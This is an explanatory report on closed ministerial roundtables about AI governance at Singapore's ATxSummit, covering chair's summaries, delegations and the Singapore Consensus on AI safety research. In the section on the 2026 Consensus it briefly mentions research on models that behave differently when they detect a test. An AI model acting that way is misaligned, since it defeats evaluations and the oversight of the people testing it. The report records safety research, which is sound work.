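# Ministerial roundtables and visiting delegations on AI governance at Singapore's ATxSummit

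## What are the closed-door sessions at ATxSummit, and how much can outsiders learn about them?

Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) is a yearly technology event first held in July 2021. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital sector, organises it with Informa, a company that runs trade fairs and conferences. Most visitors go to the trade fair, ATxEnterprise, which drew more than 22,000 people to the Singapore Expo in May 2026, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Key Highlights in 2026* (2026).

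ATxSummit is the smaller part of Asia Tech x Singapore. IMDA hosts it at the Capella hotel on Sentosa, and people can attend in person only by invitation. In 2024 people could also register to join online, according to Asia Tech x Singapore (2024). The sixth edition ran on 20 and 21 May 2026, after an opening dinner on the 19th. Two weeks beforehand, IMDA forecast in *ATxSummit 2026 Brings Global Leaders to Singapore to Chart AI's Future* (2026) that more than 4,000 leaders from over 50 countries would attend. The attendance figure that the organisers gave after the event covers only the trade fair.

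IMDA answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), called the Ministry of Communications and Information until July 2024. Josephine Teo was the minister at every edition from 2023 to 2026. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* (Teo, 2025), which opened the fifth edition, describes ATxSG as a platform for governments, companies, research institutions and civil society to discuss new technology and how to respond to it. AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and tests by which governments and companies try to steer AI, is one topic among several, alongside satellites, quantum computing and online scams. Much of the discussion of AI governance takes place on stage, but some is held in sessions closed to the press and public.

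### Who meets whom

The 2026 ATxSummit has two parts, according to its website. The Plenary is the conference, with speeches and panels, and the Village includes the roundtables, workshops and showcases around it.

The most senior of the closed meetings is Singapore's government-to-government (G2G) roundtable, also called the ministerial roundtable. Teo chairs the meeting of visiting ministers and senior officials, and in 2023, 2024 and 2025 she published an account of the discussion the same day. The themes in those years were, in order, AI governance and scams, online safety, and "digital trust", which in practice meant AI safety.

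Small states have had a separate meeting. Singapore helped set up the Forum of Small States, an informal grouping at the United Nations, in 1992, and IMDA launched its digital branch, Digital FOSS, in Geneva in October 2022. Digital FOSS's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) puts the forum's membership at 108 countries. Ambassadors and officials from member countries met Teo behind closed doors on 30 May 2024, the day before that year's ministerial roundtable. Her summary of the meeting is in IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)* (2024). The 2025 meeting was a 90-minute "fireside chat" with the minister.

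Visiting governments sometimes hold meetings too. On 20 May 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, hosted a first roundtable on AI with ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to VietnamPlus' *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026). Teo, who chairs Singapore's roundtable, attended as a participant.

Government-to-business (G2B) roundtables include companies. For 2025, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxVillage Events* (2025) advertised 33 side events, all by invitation. One brought together satellite companies and policymakers to discuss rules for space. At another, participants would hear the concerns of Singapore's competition authority about generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and Amazon Web Services would demonstrate how it tests such systems. The page described 22 of the 33 events. The ministerial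 roundtable was not among those described, but Teo announced it from the stage on the morning of the day it met.

Bilateral talks are the hardest kind of closed-door session to count, because they become public only if one side decides to mention them. Japan did so in 2025. The Digital Agency's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister Kishi attended Asian Tech×Singapore (AT×SG) 2025* (2025) reports that Kishi, Japan's parliamentary vice-minister for digital transformation, spent two days in Singapore, where he attended the roundtable and exchanged views with Teo and with British, American and Irish counterparts.

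### A visiting minister's three days in May 2026

The most detailed public account of how these sessions fit together comes from Estonia. On 14 April 2026, the Estonian economy ministry registered a letter from Estonia's embassy in Singapore and marked it as public. The letter contained Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxSummit Programme* (2026), which outlines the programming "intended for Ministers and Senior Officials only". The organisers had dated it 24 March, eight weeks before the event, so it shows only what they planned.

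Under that plan, every item on a minister's Tuesday (19 May) was by invitation only. The day began at 12:30 with a lunch discussion on policy and the International Scientific Exchange, an AI safety conference that Minister Josephine Teo had opened the day before (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). An "AI Standards Dialogue" with Amazon Web Services ran from 14:30 to 16:30, and the gala dinner followed at 19:30 in Gardens by the Bay, a waterfront park.

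Attendees spent most of Wednesday in the audience. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, had five minutes to welcome the guests, and Teo had ten for her keynote. Sessions on robots and on AI agents in companies filled the rest of the morning. Ministers then had a two-hour lunch for "Government VIPs". Panels on business and research ran through the afternoon until a reception at 16:45.

On Thursday the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, was due to open at 9:00, followed by a panel on governments' use of AI at national scale. The ministerial roundtable was scheduled from 11:00 to 13:00, "closed door, by invitation only". During those two hours, IMDA's director for AI governance was due to give a public talk on testing, followed by a panel called "Building AI's Guardrails", so a minister at the roundtable would have missed the main public discussion of safeguards. One more closed session, "AI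 on the International Stage", was scheduled from 14:00 to 15:00. The programme gives no chair, participants or description for it, and the title is too broad to show what it would cover.

The invitation-only items, excluding the dinner, add up to eight and a half hours over the three days. The ministerial roundtable takes up less than a quarter of that time. No session uses the name Digital FOSS.

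The planned dinner went ahead with Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, as guest of honour, according to IMDA's *ATxSummit 2026 Opens with Shared Regional Ambition to Harness AI* (2026). Teo gave her keynote on the Wednesday, and Banga also spoke, according to *Ajay Banga* (2026) in the Singapore weekly Tabla!. ATxSummit's *Agenda*, the later public schedule for 20 May, differs slightly from the March programme. It now lists a fireside chat with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 14:15, and the panels after him start ten or fifteen minutes later than planned. A larger difference is that the March programme did not include the US–ASEAN roundtable that same day. Washington may have arranged it late, or the organisers may have listed only their own sessions.

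The ministerial roundtable is harder to check. The public agenda for 20 May omits even that day's closed lunch, so such agendas can't be expected to confirm a closed meeting. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry, MPTC (2026), published an account of its minister's trip, which he made at Teo's invitation. The account covers the US–ASEAN roundtable, a discussion with Indonesia's delegation, and visits from Google and from Amazon's satellite business, but it doesn't mention Singapore's own roundtable. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (Teo, 2026) doesn't mention it either, but that means little because the session was still a day away. In 2025, she announced it only hours before it began.

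The list of press releases from ATxSummit (2026) doesn't mention the roundtable either. That is also weak evidence, because the list omits the roundtable summaries of earlier years, which were published on the ministry's website. More notably, Singapore seems to have published no chair's summary for 2026, after publishing one in each of the three previous years. Most likely, the ministers met and Teo issued no account, but these documents alone can't rule out that the roundtable was cancelled.

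### Chair's summaries, joint statements and readouts

Outsiders depend on written accounts of these meetings, and the accounts differ in who wrote them and who had to consent.

The chair issues a chair's summary in her own name, and the participants do not sign it or negotiate it as a joint statement. Teo's summaries open with a short paragraph giving the date and the sort of people present, then describe the meeting in phrases such as "we discussed" and "participants agreed". The three for the ministerial roundtable came out on the day of the meeting, which left delegations little time to clear the wording with their governments, though a draft could have circulated earlier.

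The summaries vary in how much detail they give about who attended. In *The ATxSG Gov to Gov Roundtable on AI Governance and Scams*, Teo (2023) wrote in a footnote that participants "included" twelve countries, so there may have been others. *Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government to Government Roundtable on Online Safety* (Teo, 2024) names no participants. *Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable on Digital Trust* (Teo, 2025) gives a total of 18 countries and international organisations, also without naming them.

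By contrast, officials negotiate a joint statement or communiqué until every government in the group can accept it, and anyone can then hold those governments to its wording. When ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, ASEAN (2026) issued a joint media statement marked "ADOPTED" at the top. On 29 May 2026, eight days after the date set for Singapore's roundtable, digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of rich democracies, agreed on a declaration in Paris with commitments on AI safety. Such negotiations take time and tend to weaken the language.

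A chair's summary rests only on the chair's judgement. Teo wrote in 2023 that participants "committed to explore anti-scam efforts together". That is decent evidence that participants sounded willing to her, but it does not bind Germany or Vietnam, which both attended.

Britain produced both kinds of text at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed a declaration, and Britain, as chair, separately issued the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) states that Britain was publishing the roundtable notes as chair and that they were not government policy. Teo's summaries include no such statement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from Bletchley, names ten countries (including Singapore), the European Union and ten companies.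 A chair can therefore publish a list of participants, so the format does not explain why the names are missing at ATxSummit.

A document's label is only a rough guide to its force. G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), which came out of a meeting of digital ministers hosted by South Africa in September 2025, reads much like a joint declaration, with the ministers reaffirming "our collective commitment". Singapore also uses the chair's summary for subjects other than AI. Its transport minister used one for a closed roundtable on shipping a month before ATxSummit 2026 (Siow, 2026, *Summary of the Singapore Maritime Week (SMW) Closed-Door Ministerial Roundtable*).

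A readout is one government's short account of a meeting it attended. In Japan's 2025 readout, Kishi's agency says he presented Japan's AI initiatives and talked about combining AI with robotics. The chair's summary of the same roundtable, by Teo, does not mention robotics. The two accounts do not conflict, but someone who read only the summary would not know the subject came up. Readouts are good evidence that a government attended and of what it wants people at home to know it said, but poor evidence of how anyone replied. A missing readout does not show that a government was absent, since many governments never write one.

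Press releases and programmes are even more limited. A release reliably records what a host launched and when, but its attendance figures are often forecasts, and its guest list may be partial. For the US–ASEAN roundtable, IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* names Amazon and Google as the companies present, while the Cambodian ministry adds Nvidia. A programme like the one in Estonia's register shows what the organisers intended and how they ranked things, but not whether anyone attended.

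### What closed doors make easier, and what they hide

According to IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2026* (2026), the G2G events are meant to let officials address common digital concerns, and the G2B roundtables are meant to build closer partnerships with industry. IMDA does not explain in that document why the sessions need to be private. The closest statement to a rationale from a Singapore minister is about a different event, the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security summit. Defence minister Chan Chun Sing said it lets leaders "speak frankly, listen carefully and find practical ways to work together" (de Souza, 2026).

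Privacy probably lets people speak more freely at ATxSummit, as it does at other closed meetings. An official can admit that a new law is not working, or that the ministry employs nobody who can test an AI model, without the press reporting it. A minister can try out an idea that the cabinet has not approved. Doing without a joint text also saves time, which is short. If a group as large as the one in 2025 had met for the two hours planned for 2026, each delegation would have had under seven minutes, even before subtracting time for the chair and any invited experts.

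Teo's three roundtable summaries record no objections. It's hard to believe there were none, given that she told the 2025 audience, hours before that year's roundtable, that every country takes its own approach to AI governance. Outsiders also cannot see how the chair's own interests shaped the account. In the same speech, Teo said that the discussion would be based on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a conference her government had hosted. Her summary then recorded that the Consensus "was acknowledged as an important document". The guests may have been enthusiastic about it, or they may have been polite to their host.

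It is also unclear what participants may repeat afterwards. Some private forums publish a rule. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the briefing for a dialogue on AI cooperation in July 2026, states that the Chatham House rule applies, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Neither Teo's summaries nor the ministers' programme contains such a rule. Japan, however, publicly described its own contribution in 2025 and published a photograph of Kishi delivering it.

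## What have ministers discussed at Singapore's own roundtables?

Josephine Teo chaired the first recorded ministerial roundtable on 7 June 2023. ATxSummit had already run twice, fully online in 2021 and partly in person in 2022 (Heng, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at Asia Tech X Singapore Summit 2022*, 2022). Ministers talked privately at both. Brunei's minister held a video meeting with Teo in 2021 (The Star, *Brunei Info minister joins Asian tech summit*, 2021) and met regional counterparts in person a year later (The Star, *Brunei minister attends Singapore tech conference*, 2022). The 2022 edition also had a public panel with an Indonesian minister, a Mongolian state secretary and the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager (Asia Tech x Singapore, *In Redefining Technology for a Better Future, Singapore calls for Openness, Vigilance*, 2022). None of these accounts mentions a closed roundtable,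 so the format probably began in 2023, though Singapore could have held one earlier without publicising it.

### June 2023: compatible rules for AI, and scams

Teo wrote that she paired AI governance with scams because both could affect trust in society. The discussion of AI began with generative models such as ChatGPT, which had been public for about six months.

According to Teo, participants "agreed" that governments should govern AI appropriately and use it for the good of humanity. They also agreed that working together and exchanging information could help them find common ground on rules, technical standards and "science-backed tools". Governments would be unlikely to reject either point.

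Participants only "encouraged" a more specific idea, greater interoperability between governance frameworks. Each country would keep its own rules but make them compatible with other countries' rules, so that a company that has tested its model for one regulator does not have to start again for the next. Teo did not say which frameworks participants had in mind or who would make them compatible. Participants also "recognised" that schools should teach AI ethics early and that retraining workers mattered.

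These verbs are only a rough guide. "Agreed" suggests she heard general assent, while "discussed" and "recognised" show little more than that the subject came up.

On scams, delegations described their own problems and countermeasures, agreed that the threat was global, and promised to explore joint efforts. This is the most specific promise in the series, as the later summaries record only general commitments to international collaboration.

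### May 2024: the small states and their playbook

The next closed session on AI was the Digital FOSS dialogue of 30 May 2024. In one official version of its summary, *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum*, Teo (2024) lists "Ministers, Ambassadors and senior government officials" as attendees, but the other version, on IMDA's website, leaves out the ministers. It is therefore unclear whether any visiting minister took part, although both versions call the meeting a ministerial dialogue.

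The agenda was cooperation on digital governance and "digital inclusivity", which means making sure that poorer countries and people also benefit from technology. Participants agreed that governments must act on inclusion, and that the Global Digital Compact, which countries were then negotiating at the United Nations, should address the problems that small states share. The second point is more specific than most in the summaries, because it concerns a text that the participants' own diplomats could try to change.

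The ministers went less far on AI. They "recognised" that it would benefit from a global approach involving governments, companies and researchers, and "acknowledged" work within Digital FOSS on an AI governance playbook for small states.

On the day of the dialogue, Rwanda and Singapore announced that they would lead work on the playbook and expected to finish by the end of 2024, according to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states* (2024). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states* reports that IMDA and Rwanda's technology ministry launched it on 22 September 2024. The launch was ahead of schedule and took place at a UN event attended by many of the governments the playbook was meant for.

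The published playbook differed somewhat from the one Teo had described in May, which was to address the challenges of designing, developing, evaluating and implementing AI systems securely. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* describes it as an anthology of how Digital FOSS members have put AI strategies and policies into practice. The law firm also says that small states have little money, small home markets, limited access to data and too few experts. For a ministry with three people working on AI, examples from similar countries may well be more useful than a technical manual. But a collection of examples does not commit members to anything, and the "new era of cooperation" that experts cited by allAfrica saw in the launch would need other evidence. According to Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states*, the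 organisers call the playbook a living document, to be updated as members gain experience.

Digital FOSS met Teo again in 2025 for the fireside chat advertised in that year's programme. Singapore seems to have published no summary, so the small states' views of the playbook in its first year are unknown.

### Deepfakes and children's safety

At the roundtable of 31 May 2024, ministers discussed online safety rather than general AI governance, focusing on children and on AI-generated misinformation and deepfakes (fabricated images, videos or recordings of real people). In *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government to Government Roundtable*, Teo (2024) reports "broad consensus" that governments urgently needed to curb online harms and that regulation had to keep pace with generative AI.

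The clearest point of agreement in that summary was that technology companies, civil society and academia "can and should do more" to protect children or warn them of risks. On their own role, participants highlighted education and "reiterated their commitment to international collaboration".

On deepfakes, participants emphasised the need for national and global governance frameworks against misuse that would still leave "maximal space for innovation". They also believed in technological safeguards and in teaching people to recognise false material. A law that makes platforms remove deepfakes quickly will also lead them to remove some satire and genuine footage. The governments present presumably disagreed about how much of that they would accept, but Teo does not describe their positions.

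In *Governance, trust and the rise of agentic AI*, the journalist Chng (2026) recalls conversations elsewhere at the summit in 2024 about how AI could drive digital transformation, bridge the digital divide and power smart cities. If her recollection is representative, much of the summit was still discussing AI's uses while the ministers discussed its harms in their closed session.

### May 2025: scientists brief the ministers

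At the roundtable on digital trust, on 28 May 2025, the ministers had a scientific document to discuss.

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore for the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The meeting led to a paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the April date twice, once under the group photograph, although IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) dates the meeting to May 2025. A committee of eight academics from universities and institutes in the United States, China, Canada and Singapore wrote a consultation draft, drawing heavily on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the writers kept the points on which diverse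 researchers broadly agreed. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA.

The paper divides the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** is about finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes standard tests of dangerous abilities, better measurement, and secure facilities in which outside auditors can examine a model without anyone stealing it. If a test showed that a model could give substantial help to people carrying out cyberattacks, for example, its developer might have to treat that as an unacceptable risk.
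- **Development** covers building systems that behave as intended. Researchers specify what the system should do, design it, and then verify that it meets the specification.
- **Control** begins once people are using the system. It covers ways to monitor an AI system and step in when it misbehaves, and research on how society can adapt.

Song and colleagues also argue that rivals have reason to share some of this work, because an accident anywhere hurts everyone. They give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. The argument suits a roundtable of competing governments, which could cooperate on tests and risk thresholds without first settling who should lead in AI.

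Teo's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025) says that technical experts outlined the three areas to the ministers, but does not name the experts. IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (PR Newswire, 2025) says the Consensus was presented "to bridge research and policies on AI safety". The Consensus itself leaves policy research out of its scope, and its contributors warn that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. A minister can learn from it that auditors need secure access to models, but not whether to make companies grant it.

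The ministers discussed policy, though in general terms. Participants agreed on the need to understand AI, its risks and the possible remedies, and that a trusted AI ecosystem was essential. They stressed the need for joint research between companies and universities, supported by government money and incentives. They also discussed impact assessments, incident reporting and AI's effect on the cybersecurity of critical systems. The summary also mentions help for small states with fewer resources and a "coalition of the willing", which presumably means that interested countries would go ahead without waiting for the rest.

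It is hard to tell how much of this came from the guests. The Consensus says that a trusted ecosystem "helps people embrace AI with confidence" and gives maximal space for innovation. In the summary, participants agree that such an ecosystem helps "citizens embrace AI with confidence" and provides "optimal room for business innovation". The phrase about maximal space for innovation had already appeared in Teo's 2024 summary, a year before the scientists met. "Science-backed tools" also appears in both the 2023 roundtable and the small states' dialogue, which had different guests. Singaporean officials most likely helped write all of these texts and reused their own vocabulary. The guests may have agreed with every word, but the summaries are better evidence of what the host wanted to record than of the words visiting ministers used.

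In 2023 participants wanted compatible governance frameworks, and in 2024 they wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology, but the words "regulation", "framework" and "governance" do not appear in the 2025 summary. Research is easier to agree on than rules because no government has to change its laws to support it, which may be why the theme appealed to a host with 18 delegations attending. Teo's job may also have influenced the choice of topics. In 2023 and 2024 she was also second minister for home affairs, a natural post from which to raise scams and online harms, and the 2025 summary no longer lists that title.

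### May 2026: a lunch with the scientists, and a roundtable without a summary

In 2026 the organisers held the scientists' conference and the ministers' meeting in the same week, after holding them a month apart in 2025. The second scientific exchange ran from 17 to 19 May at a hotel on Sentosa, according to IMDA, so the ministers' lunch discussion about the exchange and policy fell on its last day. Asia Tech x Singapore listed no speakers for the lunch and no theme for the roundtable two days later.

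The organisers' release that day, *Building AI-Ready Enterprises* (Asia Tech x Singapore, 2026), was about AI in companies. Without a chair's summary or a participant's account, it is not known what the ministers discussed at the 2026 roundtable or whether they returned to anything from 2025.

More is known about what the scientists had to offer the ministers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The finished text is dated July, so ministers in May could have seen at most a draft. The largest change from 2025 is that societal resilience, previously a subsection, became a fourth research area. It covers preparation for failures and misuse that nobody prevented. The contributors promoted it because incidents had multiplied over the year, including cyberattacks and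 AI-generated sexual images. They also gave more weight to models that anyone can download and modify, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps.

The new edition is also easier for a ministry to use. Its contributors still call it "not a policy document", but it now includes a note that sorts the research into seven policy areas, such as biological security and mental health. The entry on child safety covers deepfakes, against which ministers at the 2024 roundtable had called for technological safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe the science here as "comparatively mature". Detection tools, watermarks and filters for training data exist, though safeguards that users can't strip out of a downloaded model still need work. The main obstacle is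 getting companies to adopt common standards and use the tools. Governments can influence this, so part of the task in effect falls to ministers.

Teo's speech to the scientists on 18 May gives some idea of her concerns that week. She spoke about trust, cybersecurity, jobs and over-dependence, the danger that countries come to rely on AI systems "that they do not control and cannot fully inspect". None of her earlier summaries mentions over-dependence. She was speaking to researchers, though, and may have raised something else with her fellow ministers.

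### Who was to act, and by when?

None of the four summaries gives a deadline for any action or a way to check that it was taken. They also describe who should act only in broad terms. The summary of the 2024 roundtable lists companies, civil society and academia, and the 2025 one lists industry, universities and governments.

Teo named twelve of the countries that made the 2023 anti-scam promise. They agreed only to "explore" joint efforts, and even brief contact between two police forces would arguably have met that. Her 2024 and 2025 summaries don't mention scams, so they don't show whether the countries followed up, though some of the twelve may have done so through other channels. In her May 2026 speech, she told the scientists that AI-assisted scams had become so common "that they are not even novel to talk about". Scams could have grown despite real cooperation, so this doesn't prove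 the promise failed, but nobody outside could say what would have counted as success.

The playbook does much better on the same test because it had two named governments behind it, a date, and a result that anyone could look for. Those details appeared in the announcement by Rwanda and Singapore, but not in the summary of the dialogue, where the other small states only acknowledged the effort. The two governments had decided to do the work themselves and needed only goodwill from the other states.

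The 2025 call for publicly funded safety research falls somewhere between these cases. A year later, Teo said she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research projects the Consensus had prioritised. She did not say who had made the offers, how much they were worth, or whether any came from a government at the roundtable.

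## Which governments, international bodies and companies take part?

Josephine Teo has named the governments at only one of her ministerial roundtables, the one in June 2023. The countries she lists in a footnote are seven ASEAN members (Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam), four European Union members (Austria, Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands) and Japan. She says participants "included" these countries, so others may also have attended.

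For the other editions, outsiders have to infer who took part from guest lists, speeches and the visitors' own readouts. These often show that a minister was in Singapore but not which meetings she joined. She may have spoken on the public stage or held bilateral talks without attending the roundtable.

### Guests from 2021 to 2024

Estonia has sent the most senior foreign politicians known to have attended. President Kersti Kaljulaid led a delegation in person to the first edition in July 2021, although the summit ran online, according to *Minister Josephine Teo in Estonia to forge partnerships* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Prime Minister Kaja Kallas spoke on 6 June 2023. By then, Teo had attended both of the Tallinn Digital Summits that Kallas had hosted.

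In *Statement by Prime Minister Kaja Kallas at Asia Tech x Singapore 2023*, Kallas (2023) called for closer ties among countries that share values and respect international law. She complained that social media platforms were not doing enough about disinformation, especially in small markets like Estonia's, and that discussions of new technology often stop once someone brings up regulation. The roundtable met the next day. Teo does not include Estonia among her twelve countries, but her wording does not rule it out.

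The advance guest list in IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore, the region's most influential technology event* (2023) also names the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, and a US under secretary of commerce, Marisa Lago. Van Huffelen may well have been the Dutch participant at the roundtable, but Teo's footnote lists only countries, and the United States is not among them.

The least is publicly known about who took part in 2024. Teo named nobody at that year's roundtable, and no participant seems to have published a readout. Three weeks beforehand, IMDA's *More than 25,000 global leaders and industry decision makers gather* (2024) announced Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, the chair of the US communications regulator, Jessica Rosenworcel, and the UN secretary-general's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. It is unknown whether any of the three joined the ministerial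 roundtable. Ingabire had an obvious reason to join the separate small states' dialogue, since her government was about to lead work with Singapore on those states' AI playbook.

### Who was in the room in May 2025?

Teo said "18 countries and international organisations" attended in 2025, which could mean eighteen delegations in all or eighteen countries plus some organisations. *Secretary of State Keo Sothie Led a Delegation* (2025), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, uses the same phrase, so the ministry probably took the figure from Teo.

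Besides Cambodia, three governments had officials at the roundtable, according to accounts from their own countries. Japan's Digital Agency and Sri Lanka's High Commission in Singapore (2025) each published one, and the third is a news agency report, VietnamPlus' *Vietnam attends Singapore’s ATxSummit 2025, highlights responsible AI development* (2025). Ireland probably took part too. Ireland's Department of Enterprise's *Minister Smyth promotes Ireland’s digital and innovation agenda on visit to Singapore* (2025) is a statement of plans, but it lists the roundtable, and Japan's vice-minister met Niamh Smyth in Singapore.

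Other officials attended the summit, but no account places them at the roundtable. Yau's *A positive sum vision for the global tech race* describes a public panel with American, Rwandan and Indonesian officials. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch (Margaret Beryl Jones)* (2025) lists the British minister as a speaker on online safety.

| Delegation | Visitor | At the 2025 ministerial roundtable? | Elsewhere that week | Source |
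|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Kishi, parliamentary vice-minister | Yes, spoke | Met Singapore, Britain, the United States and Ireland | Digital Agency |
| Sri Lanka | Eranga Weeraratne, deputy minister | Yes, spoke | Met officials and companies | Sri Lanka's High Commission in Singapore |
| Vietnam | Nguyen Ngoc Lam, deputy minister of public security | Yes, spoke | Met Singapore's traffic police | VietnamPlus |
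| Cambodia | Keo Sothie, secretary of state | Yes | Attended a forum on data privacy rules | Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications |
| Ireland | Niamh Smyth, minister of state | Planned | Met Japan | Ireland's Department of Enterprise; Digital Agency |
| Britain | Baroness Jones, parliamentary under-secretary | Unknown | Met Japan; on the public speakers' list | Digital Agency; Asia Tech x Singapore |
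| United States | Stephan Lang, State Department | Unknown | Public panel; met Japan and Sri Lanka | Yau; Digital Agency |
| Rwanda | Paula Ingabire, minister | Unknown | Public panel; met Sri Lanka | Yau; Sri Lanka's High Commission in Singapore |
| Indonesia | Nezar Patria, vice minister | Unknown | Public panel | Yau |
| New Zealand | Judith Collins, minister | Unknown | Planned meeting with Ireland | Ireland's Department of Enterprise |
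| UN Development Programme | Robert Opp, chief digital officer | Unknown | Met Sri Lanka | Sri Lanka's High Commission in Singapore |

If Teo meant eighteen delegations in all, and every delegation in the table took part, at least six are still unidentified, even counting Singapore as one of the eighteen. Only Japan, Cambodia and Vietnam are on record at both the 2023 and 2025 roundtables.

The five visitors known or expected to have attended in 2025 were deputies, junior ministers and a secretary of state, and none was a full minister. This may only reflect who writes readouts, since Ingabire and Collins held full ministerial posts and may also have attended. But a deputy minister usually has less freedom to commit a government on the spot, which may help explain why the summaries contain so few commitments.

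### Two delegations, and what the readouts add

Kishi mostly held short talks with people of similar rank. He discussed training cybersecurity specialists with Baroness Jones, both countries' digital policies with Lang, and AI and robotics with Smyth. He had also raised robotics at the roundtable, so he had evidently come to promote it. The Digital Agency does not report anyone's replies or mention any agreement from these talks.

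In a meeting with Rahayu Mahzam, a minister of state in Teo's ministry, Weeraratne set out Sri Lanka's plans for AI policy, infrastructure and online government services, and asked for Singapore's technical support. At the roundtable he described his government's work on AI governance and safety. He also met Ingabire, Lang, Opp and a director of AI Singapore, the national AI programme. He discussed possible training and policy advice with IMDA, the Temasek Foundation and a financial technology network, and visited the regional headquarters of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) to talk about digital skills and working together.

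Sri Lanka's delegation had at least twelve meetings or visits besides the roundtable. For a government in its position, these were probably more useful than the roundtable, where a speaker had a few minutes and nobody was there to offer training. The High Commission's account mentions no signed document, so it is unclear whether any help followed.

According to VietnamPlus, Vietnam's Lam used the roundtable to call for a flexible legal framework harmonised across the region, with ASEAN members recognising one another's technical standards and rules for AI. He proposed regional AI research centres, links between national data centres, and a way for governments to share information and alerts. He also said governments should implement existing frameworks, such as the UN's Global Digital Compact and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme for companies that send personal data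 abroad.

Teo's summary includes almost none of this, though her phrase about "alignment" for small states may refer to it. Ireland's Department of Enterprise had also expected the ministers to examine "AI risks and regulatory strategies". The shift from rules to research between 2023 and 2025 may therefore have been sharper in the summaries than in the discussions. Teo could reasonably have left out one delegation's proposals if the others did not take them up, but the readouts don't show whether they did.

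Cambodia's account is much less useful in this respect because it follows the chair's summary closely and adds little beyond the name and rank of the person who attended.

Differences between governments were easier to hear on the public stage. On the panel that Yau describes, Lang argued that if the United States and its partners did not set global technology standards, others would. He wanted solutions led by industry. Ingabire said that countries like Rwanda have weak bargaining power, pay more for technology and get less of it. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a former Indian minister, doubted that there was a race to win. The panel still ended in broad agreement on shaping standards together.

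### The 2026 delegations

IMDA announced that government leaders from Asia, the Middle East and the United States would take part in ATxSummit in May 2026, along with the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The World Bank's president spoke on stage, and ATxSummit also lists the OECD's secretary-general and the chairman of Indonesia's National Economic Council as speakers. IMDA did not say who would represent the ITU or in what role. International organisations joined the ministers' roundtable the year before, but there is no readout of the 21 May 2026 roundtable and no other evidence of whether any of these bodies took part.

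The ASEAN ministers who had come for the previous day's meeting with the United States are the most likely to have joined the roundtable. Cambodia's Chea Vandeth held talks with Indonesia's delegation on digital governance and public services, according to MPTC. Vietnam's science minister, Vu Hai Quan, met Teo on 20 May. *Viet Nam and Singapore seek stronger cooperation in digital development, AI governance* (2026), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, reports that he proposed harmonising the region's AI governance rules and standards, much as Lam had done a year earlier. He also wanted a regular channel between the two ministries to speed up investment in undersea cables between their countries.

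Quan met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary, on the same day. They discussed semiconductors, cloud computing and AI, according to *Minister Vu Hai Quan proposed three directions to promote cooperation on AI* (2026), an article in VJST, the ministry's own journal. Quan described Vietnam's plan to regulate AI according to risk and asked for Vietnamese companies to have a larger role in US cooperation programmes. The Vietnamese accounts of both meetings list Vietnam's proposals but not the responses, and neither mentions a signed text.

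### China, India, Europe and the Gulf

Participation by Chinese companies and researchers is well documented, but participation by the Chinese government is not. Alibaba executives were on the advance lists for 2023 and 2024, and the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, was on the 2024 list. ATxSummit's agenda for 20 May 2026 lists speakers from Tencent's healthcare business and the robot maker Galbot. China also had a national pavilion at the 2023 trade fair. Teo stopped naming participating countries after 2023, so a Chinese official could have attended any of the later roundtables without being publicly identified.

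There is even less evidence that the Indian government sent anyone. Chandrasekhar was a leading figure in the governing party when he spoke in 2025, but he no longer held office.

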